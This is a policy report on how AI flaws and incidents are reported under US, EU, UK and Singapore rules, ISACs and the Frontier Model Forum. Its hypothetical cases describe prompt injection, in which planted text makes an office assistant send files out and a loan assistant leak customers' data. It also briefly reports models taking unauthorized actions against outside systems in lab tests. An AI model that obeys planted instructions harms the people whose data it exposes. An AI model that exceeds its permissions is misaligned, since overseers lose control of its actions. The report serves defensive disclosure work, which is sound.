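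California's SB 53 leaves it to employees to report dangers that haven't caused harm yet. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, a company needn't tell the state's Office of Emergency Services (OES) about a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. The law does protect employees who manage catastrophic risks if they report such a danger to the attorney general or federal authorities, but it doesn't protect the outside firms that test models for a developer.

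### What recipients may do with a report

European regulators have the strongest powers. A national regulator that receives a report under Article 73 must take appropriate measures within seven days and notify the Commission immediately. The supplier must investigate, and must inform the regulator before changing the system in any way that could affect later analysis of the cause. If the office assistant were a high-risk system, its supplier would need to save a copy of the faulty version and tell the regulator before installing a fix.

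For the high-risk systems it supervises, the AI Office can order access, inspect company premises in the EU and impose fines. It must publish its decisions on violations. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information about general-purpose models, gain access to them or order their recall, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Under the Code, submitting a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but regulators can still investigate what it describes.

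OES has to review developers' reports and may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies after considering the risks to trade secrets and security. It can't order a developer to fix a model. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that fails to report, but this penalty is for not reporting, rather than for the flaw itself. The Institute for Law & AI finds it unclear what consequences a report will have.

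None of the four duties requires the recipient of a report to warn other developers whose models may have the same flaw. The Code comes closest, because a developer may have to update its own Model Report after an incident or near miss involving a similar model. But the developer can do this only if it knows about the incident, and the AI Office is allowed, but not required, to tell it.

### Reports from outsiders

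Anyone may report a critical safety incident to OES, which can decide whether to review it. New York's new office must also accept reports from the public. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* lists what these reports must contain: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. A researcher with an unused jailbreak would have trouble giving reasons it qualifies, since the jailbreak alone isn't an incident.

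In the EU, developers that follow the Code must tell users, other companies and the public about any direct channels for reporting serious incidents to the developer or the authorities. Anyone who believes a company has violated the AI Act can also file a complaint with a regulator, though a jailbreak alone doesn't prove a violation. The AI Office can act on complaints about the systems it supervises.

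The Code is more useful to researchers who qualify as independent external evaluators. Developers must give an adequate number of these evaluators free access to their most capable models, and may not retaliate against them for testing or publishing if the evaluators follow certain rules. One rule is to respect the developer's disclosure procedure, which normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days. That is about six weeks, close to the 45 days that CERT/CC allows. A developer can insist on a longer delay only in exceptional cases, for example if publication would materially increase the risk. Researchers can't count on these terms unless a developer has selected them.

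### Published summaries

The public has seen very little of what developers have reported under these laws. CalMatters (2025) reported that Californians can't obtain incident reports through records requests, and that even the versions lawmakers receive may have trade secrets blacked out. OES must publish anonymized, aggregated information once a year. Its first report is due on January 1, 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. That page listed no filed reports in August 2026.

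The AI Office doesn't seem to have published a count of the incidents reported under Article 55, although the reporting duty has applied for more than a year. A low count would be hard to interpret, because it could mean either that powerful models had caused little serious harm or that developers rarely learned when their models were involved.

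## Information-sharing centers and the proposed AI center

A regulator that receives a report under an AI law usually doesn't have to warn other organizations with the same flaw. Information sharing and analysis centers (ISACs) exist to give such warnings, at least to their own members. They are well suited to sharing the web addresses attackers use, but less suited to describing weaknesses in a model's behavior. In July 2025, the US government proposed a center devoted to AI, but it doesn't seem to have opened one.

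### How an ISAC works for a member

CISA's *Information Sharing and Awareness* describes ISACs as nonprofits formed by critical infrastructure owners and operators to share information between government and industry. The National Council of ISACs has nearly 30 member centers, according to TechRadar's *Making the case for a unified threat intelligence model*.

Members largely fund and run the centers. Space ISAC, which watches for threats to satellites and other space systems, has more than 120 members, according to congressional testimony by its board chair (Visner, 2026). Its watch center in Colorado combines information from members with data from partners and public sources. Space ISAC also has agreements with several US agencies and foreign authorities.

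If a hospital caught its AI office assistant sending files to an unknown address, an employee might fill in a form on the members' website of the hospital's information-sharing center, choose a Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) label, and ask the center to leave out the hospital's name. An analyst would check whether other members had seen the same address, remove details that could identify the hospital, and write an alert. The center would send the alert to its members and, if the label allowed, to CISA and other centers. Members who found the address in their own logs would write back, so the analyst could see whether the attack was spreading.

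Anonymity helps members start sharing, but naming contributors may encourage others to share more. In the early days of FS-ISAC, the financial sector's center, banks were reluctant to attach their names to what they sent, which discouraged others from sharing. Denise Anderson, who leads Health-ISAC, told a conference panel that members shared more once they saw who else was sharing (Cybersecurity Dive, 2026).

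An independent researcher usually can't join an ISAC. If the finding affects a particular hospital or utility, the researcher can ask that organization to pass it on to the ISAC. The supplier still needs a separate report.

How well the centers can work with government depends on the agency they deal with. *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (Axios, 2026) cites an industry source who said that staff cuts at CISA had made it harder for companies to know whom to share threat information with. CISA also hadn't replaced its chief AI officer, who left in 2025.

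### Which parts of a report travel well

Other members can use some parts of the hospital's report immediately, while other parts are useful mainly to the assistant's supplier.

| Part of the report | Use to another member |
|---|---|
| The address that received the files | Block it and search old logs for it |
| The product and version | Check for an affected copy, if the software runs on the member's own machines |
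| The workaround | Turn off file sending until the supplier has a fix |
| The planted text | Limited, since an attacker can reword it |
| The success rate | Limited, since it depends on the assistant's settings and permissions |

A security program can check thousands of addresses or file hashes automatically because it only has to look for exact matches. A filter that looks for one planted sentence would miss a paraphrase, and anyone who received the sentence could reuse it. A general description of the attack is safer to share and covers more variants, but someone has to turn it into a test or a setting.

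A success rate can mislead other members. If the attack worked in 28% of trials at one hospital, it might never work at a second hospital whose assistant can't send files, and might work more often at a third that uses an older model. The first hospital should therefore send the full report only to the supplier and give its ISAC a shorter one with the address, the product, the workaround and a general description of the attack.

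Anderson said Health-ISAC was looking into using AI to distribute alerts faster. Pam Lindemoen of the retail and hospitality center worried that AI analysis would make it harder to trace where information came from, so members would trust it less. The planted text in a report of prompt injection might also manipulate an AI tool that reads the report.

### What the health, state and telecom centers do about AI

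Much of what ISACs share about "AI threats" is about attackers who use AI, not flaws in AI systems. If a criminal uses a chatbot to write a convincing phishing email, the recipient can block the sender as usual, largely regardless of which model wrote it. A flaw in an AI system matters to members because they run that system themselves.

Health-ISAC has done the most specific work on flaws in members' own AI products. Its July 2026 report, summarized in Healthcare Innovation's *Health-ISAC Report Warns Healthcare Leaders to Strengthen AI Supply Chain Oversight*, covers the risks of buying AI from suppliers. Models are now built into health records, medical devices and billing systems, and hospitals often can't see how a supplier trained or updated them. Health-ISAC recommends asking suppliers about the models, training data and subcontractors they use, and monitoring AI systems after purchase.

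It also recommends contracts that cover incident reporting and model updates. This may be its most useful suggestion, because a hospital can't rely on anyone but the supplier to tell it about a behavioral flaw. A contract could require the supplier to warn the hospital before replacing the underlying model, or when planted text has made the assistant leak another customer's files. A small clinic may lack the bargaining power to get such terms, but Health-ISAC could help by publishing standard wording.

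The center also has an AI working group and passes on other sectors' material. In September 2025, Health-ISAC (2025) shared a series of FS-ISAC papers with its members, including one on adversarial AI and a guide to assessing generative AI vendors. Health-ISAC's bulletin *Hacking Healthcare* (2026) covered flaws found by AI and reported that NIST was considering changes to the National Vulnerability Database in response to AI.

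The Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC) serves state, local, tribal and territorial governments. On September 3, 2026, its parent organization, the Center for Internet Security (2026), announced a pilot with OpenAI. Participants will use OpenAI's technology to find, confirm and prioritize weaknesses in their systems and to help fix them. The organizers plan to publish guidance based on the results.

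The pilot could help local governments greatly. Many have fewer than five dedicated security employees, according to SC Media's *Center for Internet Security partners with OpenAI for AI cybersecurity pilot* (2026), and have had to handle more of their own defense since federal support for MS-ISAC changed. But the pilot uses AI to look for ordinary weaknesses, and the announcement doesn't describe a way to report flaws in the AI itself. A county that found OpenAI's tool following instructions planted in a log file would presumably have to tell OpenAI directly.

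Eight telecom companies, including AT&T, Comcast, T-Mobile and Verizon, announced a new center called C2 ISAC in May 2026. Their security chiefs form its first board, and its executive director, Valerie Moon, previously worked at CISA and the FBI. In *US Comms Giants Unite for New Cyber Initiative*, McCann (2026) attributes the timing partly to AI, which lets attackers find and exploit weaknesses faster. Chinese hacking was probably another reason. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, who testified at the same hearing as Visner, said Chinese hackers had broken into at least nine US telecom networks, including those of AT&T, T-Mobile and Verizon.

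C2 ISAC is meant to help its members defend against attackers, including those who use AI. A member that found a flaw in a customer-service bot could presumably warn the others, but this isn't the center's stated purpose.

### The plan for an AI-ISAC

The Trump administration proposed an AI-ISAC in its AI Action Plan of July 23, 2025. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) would be responsible for the center, working with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the Office of the National Cyber Director. The center would share "AI-security threat information and intelligence" across critical infrastructure sectors. Cybersecurity Dive noted that it would be the first ISAC for a technology rather than a sector, and expected it to cover both vulnerabilities in AI models and attacks that use AI.

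On February 3, 2026, Nick Andersen, then CISA's executive assistant director for cybersecurity, told reporters that a "pre-decisional memo" was going through the government, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*. He said several options were still open and he knew of no launch date.

As of early December 2026, the government doesn't seem to have announced an opening, a location or a membership policy for the AI-ISAC. In September, the law firm Wiley's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* surveyed companies' new federal, state and private options for sharing AI-discovered vulnerabilities but didn't mention the center. On November 12, the White House's AI task force was still discussing how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), which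 relied on Reuters. The government may not have dropped the plan, but companies can't currently send reports to the center.

CISA's standing in the administration may be part of the problem. Geller (2026) reported in *As the White House touts its AI task force* that CISA was missing from public discussion of the task force, and that experts said the group could have trouble working with infrastructure operators without the agency. DHS would need CISA's contacts with those operators to make an AI-ISAC useful.

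(A private group has also used the name AI ISAC. The podcast Redefining CyberSecurity interviewed its director, Sidney Pearl. Anyone who searches for the government's center should check which organization they have found.)

The Gold Eagle clearinghouse doesn't replace the proposed AI-ISAC. Gold Eagle handles software flaws that AI systems find, while the AI-ISAC would share information about threats to and from AI. For example, the AI-ISAC could warn a hospital about an AI office assistant that follows instructions planted in text, a problem Gold Eagle may not accept reports about. The two would overlap when an AI model finds a coding error in another AI product. Gold Eagle could then coordinate the repair while the AI-ISAC warned the product's users.

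### A new center or the existing ones?

The administration's main argument for the center is that AI security affects every sector. A bank, a hospital and a water utility may use the same AI assistant but belong to three different ISACs. An analyst at a single AI center could notice that all three had the same problem and contact the developer once. AI companies could also brief the government there, and agencies could then warn everyone else.

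IT-ISAC, the information technology industry's center, disagrees. Its *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* argues that AI is only one of many tools attackers use, and that nobody has created separate ISACs for phishing or malware. ISACs already discuss AI threats and exchange information through their national council, and IT-ISAC has its own forums for the subject. The government already has trusted ways to send ISACs sensitive information, and could use them now to share what it knows about AI threats. A sector's own center also knows its members' systems. Health-ISAC, for example, is more likely than a general AI center to know what could go wrong if a hospital turned off an assistant.

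IT-ISAC has an interest in the outcome, since a new center could compete with it for members and government attention. Its comparison with phishing is still convincing for attackers who use AI. It is less convincing for flaws in AI, because a model, unlike phishing, has a developer who could reduce the problem for everyone. That developer needs details that an information-sharing center for hospitals may not know to collect. IT-ISAC could fill this gap by working more closely with AI developers, without the government creating a new center.

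Chris Meserole, who directs the Frontier Model Forum, the AI developers' industry group, also wants to build on existing channels. He told Congress in June 2026 that strengthening trusted relationships would be faster than starting institutions from scratch (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). He also asked for clearer guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law. That more than 16 months have passed without an AI-ISAC seems to support his point about speed. A new body doesn't have to take that long, since Gold Eagle opened six weeks after the president ordered it, but Gold Eagle had CERT/CC's existing VINCE platform to rely on.

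Andersen also wanted to avoid duplication, though reports differ on who might cause it. According to Cybersecurity Dive, he wanted to get the center right so that industry wouldn't later create "a separate, parallel group". CyberScoop's *What’s next for DHS’s forthcoming replacement critical infrastructure protection panel* describes the concern as a government body running parallel to industry's efforts. It is realistic that industry might create a parallel group, since telecom companies founded C2 ISAC even though their sector has had a center linked to the government since 1984.

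It is also unclear who would belong to an AI-ISAC. An ordinary ISAC serves a recognized sector, but AI isn't one of the 16 critical infrastructure sectors. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) describes a proposal from the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation to add AI to the list, with CISA in charge of protecting it. The sector would include model developers, data centers and chipmakers. Designation would bring federal services such as threat intelligence and help with incidents, but Matt Hayden, a former DHS official, predicted that agencies would fight over which one would lead. The proposal would also leave out most companies that merely use AI, although they are the ones that need warnings about a flawed assistant. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) proposes another body, an AI threat fusion center.

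### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

AI developers already have a private channel for sharing flaws with each other. In March 2025 all members of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement, announced in *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The agreement covers three kinds of information:

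- vulnerabilities in frontier models, such as jailbreaks and data poisoning;
- threats, such as people trying to gain unauthorized access to a model;
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks.

Prompts are useful here because every recipient builds or runs models and can test the prompts on them. If Anthropic shares a collection of jailbreaks, OpenAI can try them on its own model and train it to resist them. The agreement limits recipients to nine categories of use, all related to safety or security. The permitted uses include testing models, improving safeguards and planning for incidents, but not making a model more capable in general.

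According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026, members had shared security vulnerabilities and repositories of jailbreaks. They had also used the agreement to develop test data on prompts that could serve both harmless and dangerous purposes. In May, the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) said that sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements". Neither document says how many flaws members shared or fixed, so it is hard to tell how much of what they find they share.

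The Forum's small membership is a more obvious weakness. Of the seven suppliers that CERT/CC notified about the two shared jailbreaks in 2025, three (DeepSeek, Mistral AI and X) don't belong to the Forum. The Forum said in both 2026 documents that it planned to include other frontier AI companies. It also wants to explore sharing with governments, but hospitals and other customers are not part of the agreement. A developer could learn of a jailbreak through the Forum and quietly mitigate it, and a company that had built a support bot on the model might never hear about it.

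Outside researchers can't submit findings under the agreement either, but a researcher whose jailbreak works on several models can report it to one member and ask that company to share it with the rest. This could help someone who has signed a nondisclosure agreement and isn't sure whether they may contact the other developers. This route works best for the most dangerous jailbreaks, since the Forum concentrates on large-scale risks. A flaw that makes an assistant leak one customer's invoices may be too minor to share this way.

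The Forum also warns that companies will share less if taking part can trigger a legal duty to report. This could happen under the EU's Code of Practice. If a company learns of a competitor's incident through the Forum, it can protect its own model sooner, but it may also have to update its Model Report and explain the problem to the AI Office.

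## Channels in the financial sector

Banks are familiar with the Frontier Model Forum's concern that sharing a finding may create a duty to report it. They exchange more threat information than most companies and answer to more regulators. A bank that finds a flaw in an AI product can report it to many organizations, so its main problem is working out which ones it must tell, and by when.

Finance has so many channels partly because attacks on it are profitable and spread easily. *A Mythos moment*, a Bank for International Settlements bulletin by Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues (2026), describes finance as one of the most targeted and most densely interconnected sectors. If one large bank can't send payments, others soon run short of money they were expecting. Many banks also depend on the same technology companies, which members of FS-ISAC, the sector's information-sharing center, named as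 their top concern, according to the center. Banks can also afford to take part. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that banks "have the strongest cybersecurity departments" and that other industries could learn from them, FedScoop reported.

### Whom a bank can tell

Suppose a New York bank buys an AI assistant that reads loan applications and answers applicants' questions. A bank tester hides a sentence in a PDF, and the assistant's reply includes details from other customers' files. This is a behavioral flaw like the one in the office assistant, but here the victim is a regulated company that didn't build the product.

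Only the supplier can change the assistant for all its customers, but the Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center (FS-ISAC), founded in 1999, can warn the other banks that use it. Its members hold $100 trillion in assets across 75 countries, according to FS-ISAC. After several incidents at major suppliers, the center introduced Rapid Response Calls and security advisories to alert members quickly. A flaw in an assistant that hundreds of banks had bought would be a reasonable subject for such a call.

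The Financial Services Sector Coordinating Council (FSSCC) handles slower work. American Banker's *Treasury issues new AI risk tools for banks* describes it as the private, industry-led half of a partnership with government. The other half is the Financial and Banking Information Infrastructure Committee (FBIIC), which brings together federal and state regulators. If many banks found that their contracts didn't entitle them to hear about AI vulnerabilities, the FSSCC could raise this with the regulators, but neither body is the place to send a working attack.

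The Treasury Department is the government's lead cybersecurity partner for financial services. It can bring regulators, banks and suppliers together, but it doesn't examine most banks itself. Bank supervisors do that, and they can demand records from a bank or press it to stop using an AI assistant. They usually have less power over the company that made the assistant.

### The first days, hour by hour

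The bank in this example has a New York charter, so both the state's Department of Financial Services (DFS) and the Federal Reserve supervise it. Its first week might look like this:

| Time | What happens | Voluntary or compulsory? |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday, 9:00 | The tester makes the assistant leak details of invented customers | No legal duty yet |
| 10:00 | The bank cuts off the assistant's access to other applicants' files | Voluntary, though supervisors would expect it |
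| 11:00 | It sends the supplier the test file and the success rate | Voluntary, unless the contract requires it |
| 14:00 | It sends FS-ISAC the product, version and workaround, labeled TLP:AMBER | Voluntary |
| 16:00 | It calls its contact at the Federal Reserve | Voluntary |
| Wednesday, 11:00 | Old logs show that a real applicant used the same trick and obtained 300 customers' Social Security numbers | The bank now has an incident |
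| Wednesday afternoon | It tells the Federal Reserve about the stolen data | Compulsory in practice, "as soon as possible" |
| Thursday, 23:00 | 36 hours have passed since the discovery | Federal deadline, if the incident seriously disrupts the bank's services |
| Saturday, 11:00 | 72 hours have passed | New York's deadline |

The federal 36-hour rule took effect in 2022. It covers incidents that have caused actual harm to a system or its information and that have seriously disrupted the bank's services or probably will. A test on invented customers doesn't qualify, and the theft might not either. If employees can read loan applications by hand while the assistant is off, customers may hardly notice. But if the bank depends on the assistant so heavily that turning it off stops lending, the incident could fall under the rule.

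New York's rule applies more clearly, because it covers any incident that the bank must report to another public authority, and the theft of 300 Social Security numbers is such an incident. The bank must also notify the affected customers. If the thief used the data to commit fraud involving $5,000 or more, the bank must file a suspicious activity report with a Treasury bureau, normally within 30 days.

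The steps the bank took on Tuesday were all voluntary, yet they did the most to protect other banks. A cautious lawyer might have delayed the notice to FS-ISAC until the engineers finished their analysis, and by then the same applicant could have tried the trick on five more lenders.

The other banks can't rely on the supplier to warn them. Under the federal rule, a company that provides services to banks must tell the affected banks about an incident only if it disrupts those services for four hours or more, or is likely to. The rule doesn't cover an assistant that gives away customers' data while working normally. Like a hospital, a bank has to get a requirement to warn it of such leaks written into its contract.

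The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects the technical details that a bank sends to FS-ISAC and its federal regulator, but it may not protect an email sent directly to Treasury. If the act expires, the bank must still file compulsory reports, but any new voluntary reports will lack the act's protection.

### What FS-ISAC does about AI

FS-ISAC's AI Risk Working Group publishes guidance for executives on subjects such as data governance and deepfakes, and technical frameworks that a bank can adapt to its size. Most of this was advice on using AI safely or recognizing criminals who use it until 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos changed the emphasis.

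FS-ISAC's *Sector Risk Advisory* (2026), published on April 19, makes nine recommendations for dealing with models that can find flaws and combine them into working attacks. It tells banks to assume that attackers are already using every newly found vulnerability, or soon will be, and to patch in days instead of weeks. The advisory is labeled "TLP WHITE", the old name for TLP:CLEAR, so anyone may read it. FS-ISAC wanted to reach suppliers as well as banks, and asked members to work with suppliers to find flaws and test fixes before disclosure.

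The April advice was soon out of date. FS-ISAC's *Updated Sector Risk Advisory* has 12 actions and draws on the experience of members with access to frontier models. It gives banks "hours or days" to patch and allows third-party software to be only one major version behind the current one, down from two in April.

Some of the advice is hard to reconcile. Members should install fixes almost immediately but wait before adopting new open-source software or models, so that someone has time to notice problems. Waiting can help, since a bank that let new packages sit for a week would have avoided the torchtriton attack on PyTorch. But a new release often combines new features with security fixes, so a bank can't delay the features without also delaying the fixes.

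FS-ISAC also encourages members to join supplier programs that give them fixes before public release. These programs help the banks that are admitted, but they also increase the number of people who could leak an unpublished flaw, as happened with PHP. Large banks seem more likely to be admitted than credit unions, which often have nobody free to test an early patch.

The update recommends separating a model "from the authority to act", which is its most useful addition for behavioral flaws. Ordinary code should check permissions, carry out approved actions and log the results, and the model shouldn't hold passwords or keys. In the loan assistant's case, the model could still follow the hidden sentence and request another customer's file, but the permission check would block the request. A bank can make this change without knowing the exact wording of the attack, which makes the recommendation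 a good one to share.

The update asks members to tell FS-ISAC about AI-enabled attack techniques, the capabilities of new models, and the tools attackers have adopted. It doesn't specifically ask for reports of flaws in the AI products members have bought. A member can still report such a flaw as an ordinary threat, as the bank in the example did, but would have to decide for itself what to include.

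FS-ISAC doesn't appear to have announced an exercise on a flaw in a shared AI model. The tabletop exercise at its Americas summit in March 2026 was about undersea cables. Cable breaks are a real danger to banks, but they are easy to confirm. An exercise on an AI assistant that leaks information would call for different skills, because participants would have to decide whether 14 leaks in 50 trials were enough reason for dozens of banks to turn off the same product.

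### Treasury's AI guidance and its role in Gold Eagle

Treasury worked with the sector on AI well before Gold Eagle. The FSSCC and FBIIC formed an Artificial Intelligence Executive Oversight Group of senior bankers and regulators. In February 2026 Treasury began releasing six resources from this group, meant especially for small and mid-sized institutions, according to *Treasury Announces Public-Private Initiative to Strengthen Cybersecurity and Risk Management for AI*.

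The first two resources were a shared vocabulary and a risk framework. The framework adapts NIST's general guidance on AI risk to banking, according to the Treasury Department's *Treasury Releases Two New Resources to Guide AI Use*. Neither gives banks a new place to report a flaw, but the vocabulary could help them describe flaws consistently. If one bank files a case as "prompt injection" and another files the same problem as "data leakage by vendor", an analyst may not connect them.

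*Treasury Introduces Private-Public Initiative to Advance Secure AI Adoption Across Financial Institutions* (Collins, 2026) describes a further program from March, which brings regulators together with leaders of financial and technology companies. Including technology companies matters because the earlier partnership consisted mainly of banks and their regulators, who can agree on what a good flaw report contains but can't make an AI developer act on it.

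These contacts are one explanation for Treasury's role in Gold Eagle. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, interprets the choice of Treasury as a sign of how much the administration cares about protecting finance. It adds that the choice probably also reflects Bessent's own efforts to bring industry and model developers together. In ClearanceJobs' *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cyber Initiative to Counter Emerging Threats* (2026), Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs similarly took Treasury's leadership to mean that the administration sees AI-found flaws mainly as an economic and systemic risk.

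Others would have expected CISA to lead, and Representative Michael McCaul, a Texas Republican, asked Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin at a hearing why it didn't. CISA's weakness may be part of the reason. The administration has cut its staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials, according to the Brennan Center, a policy institute that has often criticized the administration. The center thinks the executive order is meant to have Treasury fill the gap. CISA's condition is a practical reason to choose another agency in 2026, but the administration caused much of the damage and could reverse it. Treasury would still have to rely on CISA's contacts outside finance.

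Banks have a more specific reason to be careful, because the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, is a bureau of Treasury. A national bank that gives Gold Eagle a list of flaws in its own systems is therefore giving it to its supervisor's parent department. The 2015 act limits how regulators can use such information.

Participation may also become less voluntary. According to Consumer Finance Monitor, a law blog, banking agencies could eventually treat participation in Gold Eagle, or at least attention to its warnings, as part of sound risk management. Examiners could apply this pressure without a new rule, simply by asking a bank why it ignored a warning that its competitors acted on.

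### The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to European banks, insurers and most other financial companies since January 2025. It has separate rules for an incident that has happened and for a threat that might cause one.

Article 19 requires a financial company to report a major technology incident to its national supervisor. For the largest banks, the national supervisor passes the report to the European Central Bank (ECB). The company must send a first notice within four hours of classifying the incident as major, and normally within 24 hours of learning about the incident. An intermediate report is due within 72 hours of the first notice, and a final report within a month of the intermediate one.

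If the bank with the loan assistant were in Frankfurt, it would learn of the theft at 11:00 on Wednesday. If it classified the theft as major at 15:00, its first notice would be due at 19:00 the same evening. An incident usually has to affect a critical or important function to count as major, so the answer could depend on how much the bank's lending relies on the assistant. The duty falls on the bank even if the supplier caused the problem. (The supplier might separately owe a report under the Cyber Resilience Act.)

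Before the bank found the theft, it could have used a different part of Article 19, which lets companies voluntarily notify supervisors of a "significant cyber threat", meaning one with the potential to cause a major incident. This is one of the few official channels in which a bank can report a behavioral flaw that nobody has exploited and be sure that the recipient is allowed to consider it. A flaw in a loan assistant with access to thousands of files would be a good candidate, while a chatbot's rude answers would not.

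Article 45 lets financial firms exchange threat information with each other, including attack techniques and security alerts, within trusted groups. A group needs rules that protect business secrets and personal data and respect competition law, and each member must tell its supervisor when it joins or leaves. The group can decide whether to involve public authorities and technology suppliers.

Article 45 confirms that sharing is legitimate, but it gives less protection than the 2015 US act because privacy and competition law still apply.

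The option to include suppliers is especially valuable for AI. An AI assistant's developer could join the discussion, test the attack on other customers' versions and tell the group when a fix was ready. Banks might speak less freely with the supplier listening, particularly if they were negotiating a new contract. A group could solve this by keeping a separate channel for its financial members.

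### The UK and Singapore

In the UK, the Bank of England works with the industry through the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group (CMORG), which brings together financial firms, their trade body UK Finance and the authorities. Like the FSSCC, CMORG deals with shared problems and guidance rather than urgent reports. Banks exchange live threat information through the Financial Sector Cyber Collaboration Centre, which works with the National Cyber Security Centre.

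The UK regulators' general principles also require firms to disclose anything of which the regulator would reasonably expect notice, even if no specific reporting rule covers it. This duty is vaguer than DORA's, but it could cover a flaw that nobody has exploited. For example, a bank that discovered its assistant could empty customers' accounts would find it hard to argue that the regulator wouldn't expect to be told.

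Singapore has one of the strictest deadlines for reporting incidents. Under the technology risk rules of the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), a bank must notify MAS within one hour of discovering a severe incident and explain the cause within 14 days. FS-ISAC opened a regional analysis center in Singapore with MAS's support in 2017, so the regulator also has close ties to the voluntary channel.

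An international bank may have to satisfy several of these rules at once:

| Place | First notice due | When the deadline starts to run |
|---|---|---|
| US, federal rule | 36 hours | The bank determines that an incident has seriously disrupted its services or probably will |
| New York | 72 hours | The bank determines that a reportable incident has occurred |
| EU | 4 hours, and normally within 24 hours of learning of the incident | The bank classifies the incident as major |
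| UK | Immediately | The firm becomes aware of a sufficiently serious matter |
| Singapore | 1 hour | The bank discovers an incident with a severe or material impact |

The Singapore branch might have to call MAS before headquarters knew whether the cause was hidden text, a coding error or an employee's mistake. A one-hour notice about an AI product will often contain little more than the fact that something went wrong. The supervisor can use it to ask other banks whether they see the same problem. The supplier's engineers need more information to investigate, so the bank still needs to send them a detailed report.

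### How supervisors and banks responded to Mythos

In April 2026 Bessent and Jerome Powell, then the Federal Reserve's chair, met major US banks to discuss what Mythos could do. Regulators elsewhere soon followed, and most told banks to fix flaws faster under existing rules.

In May, New York's Department of Financial Services (DFS) issued an advisory that pointed firms back to Part 500, the state's existing cybersecurity regulation. Security Boulevard's *NYDFS to Financial Sector AI Is No Longer Just an Innovation Risk* (2026) argued that the advisory still raised the standard, because what counts as a reasonable precaution depends on how fast attackers can move. A bank that took 30 days to patch might have complied in 2024 but not in 2026, even though the text of the regulation had not changed.

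UK regulators told firms to prepare for outsiders finding flaws "at scale", including in open-source software and suppliers' products, according to Linklaters' *What Claude Mythos means for financial services firms’ operational resilience*. So a bank may have to deal with hundreds of findings about software it didn't write and can't fix.

In July the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors risks to the EU's financial system as a whole, issued a formal warning about frontier AI's cyber capabilities. Regulation Tomorrow's *ESRB warning on frontier AI models and ECB writes to significant institutions* (2026) reports that the ECB wrote to the large banks it supervises and that the EU's three financial supervisory authorities backed the warning. The ESRB's longer note, *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026), identifies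 common exposures and the loss of time to defend as particular dangers.

At the end of August, the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, called the cyber risk from frontier AI its "most immediate concern". Martin (2026), in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*, reported that the board's chair, Andrew Bailey, had asked banks and technology suppliers to prepare for attacks that disrupt many firms at once. The warning came after models had taken unauthorized actions against outside systems during tests at several AI labs and the UK's AI Security Institute. Those incidents were failures of the models' behavior, so the concern extended beyond criminals using AI to find coding errors.

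The OCC released a supervisory framework for banks' use of AI in November. By then, supervisors had told banks a good deal about how to protect themselves but less about what to do after finding a behavioral flaw. An examiner can compare dates to see whether a patch was late, but has no similar test for whether a bank told enough people about a flaw in an AI assistant's behavior.

Banks have complained mostly about the cost. PYMNTS's *Banks Grow Weary Over Cost of AI-Powered Threat Protections* (2026) reported that JPMorganChase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, compared paying AI companies for protection from AI threats to "buying a fire extinguisher from the arsonists". The comparison is unfair in that the coding errors existed before the models found them, but Dimon has a point about bargaining power. A bank that relies on one AI company to scan its code, run its customer service and report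 new threats can't easily drop that company or complain loudly about its flaws. FS-ISAC's updated advisory suggests using several models and keeping tests that work with any of them. Large banks can do that, but a community bank may have to depend on whichever model its main software supplier has chosen.

### When a regulator is hacked

The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that collects suspicious activity reports, disclosed on November 24, 2026, that an intruder had gained access to "a limited subset of its systems". FinCEN took some systems offline. Its filing website kept working, though some services could be unavailable, and it asked banks to call a hotline to get urgent reports to law enforcement, according to *Treasury's FinCEN takes systems offline after cybersecurity incident* (Greig, 2026).

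The FBI and CISA joined the investigation. FinCEN said there was no evidence that the intruder had reached the databases of bank reports or company ownership. Two days later, Constantin (2026) noted in *FinCEN hack* that FinCEN hadn't said what the intruder had reached. FinCEN gave affected filers until December 30. Gold Eagle is a separate Treasury program, and nothing published about the incident suggests that anyone took its data.

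The bank with the loan assistant might have had to send FinCEN a report that same week, and couldn't have refused on the ground that the recipient had just been hacked. A bank that distrusts FS-ISAC's security can leave out details or stop sharing, but the disadvantage of compulsory channels is that it has to keep giving supervisors what the law requires. Supervisors' records are also unusually useful to a thief because they can show which banks still haven't fixed a weakness in a product, whereas a supplier's files may describe only the weakness itself.

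The FinCEN case is one of several. Chinese state-backed groups were suspected of breaking into Treasury systems in 2024 and 2025, and the CIA reportedly suffered a breach on the day of FinCEN's announcement. Banks therefore have good reason to tell a supervisor the cause, the damage and the remedy, but to share the working attack only with the supplier unless the supervisor asks for it.

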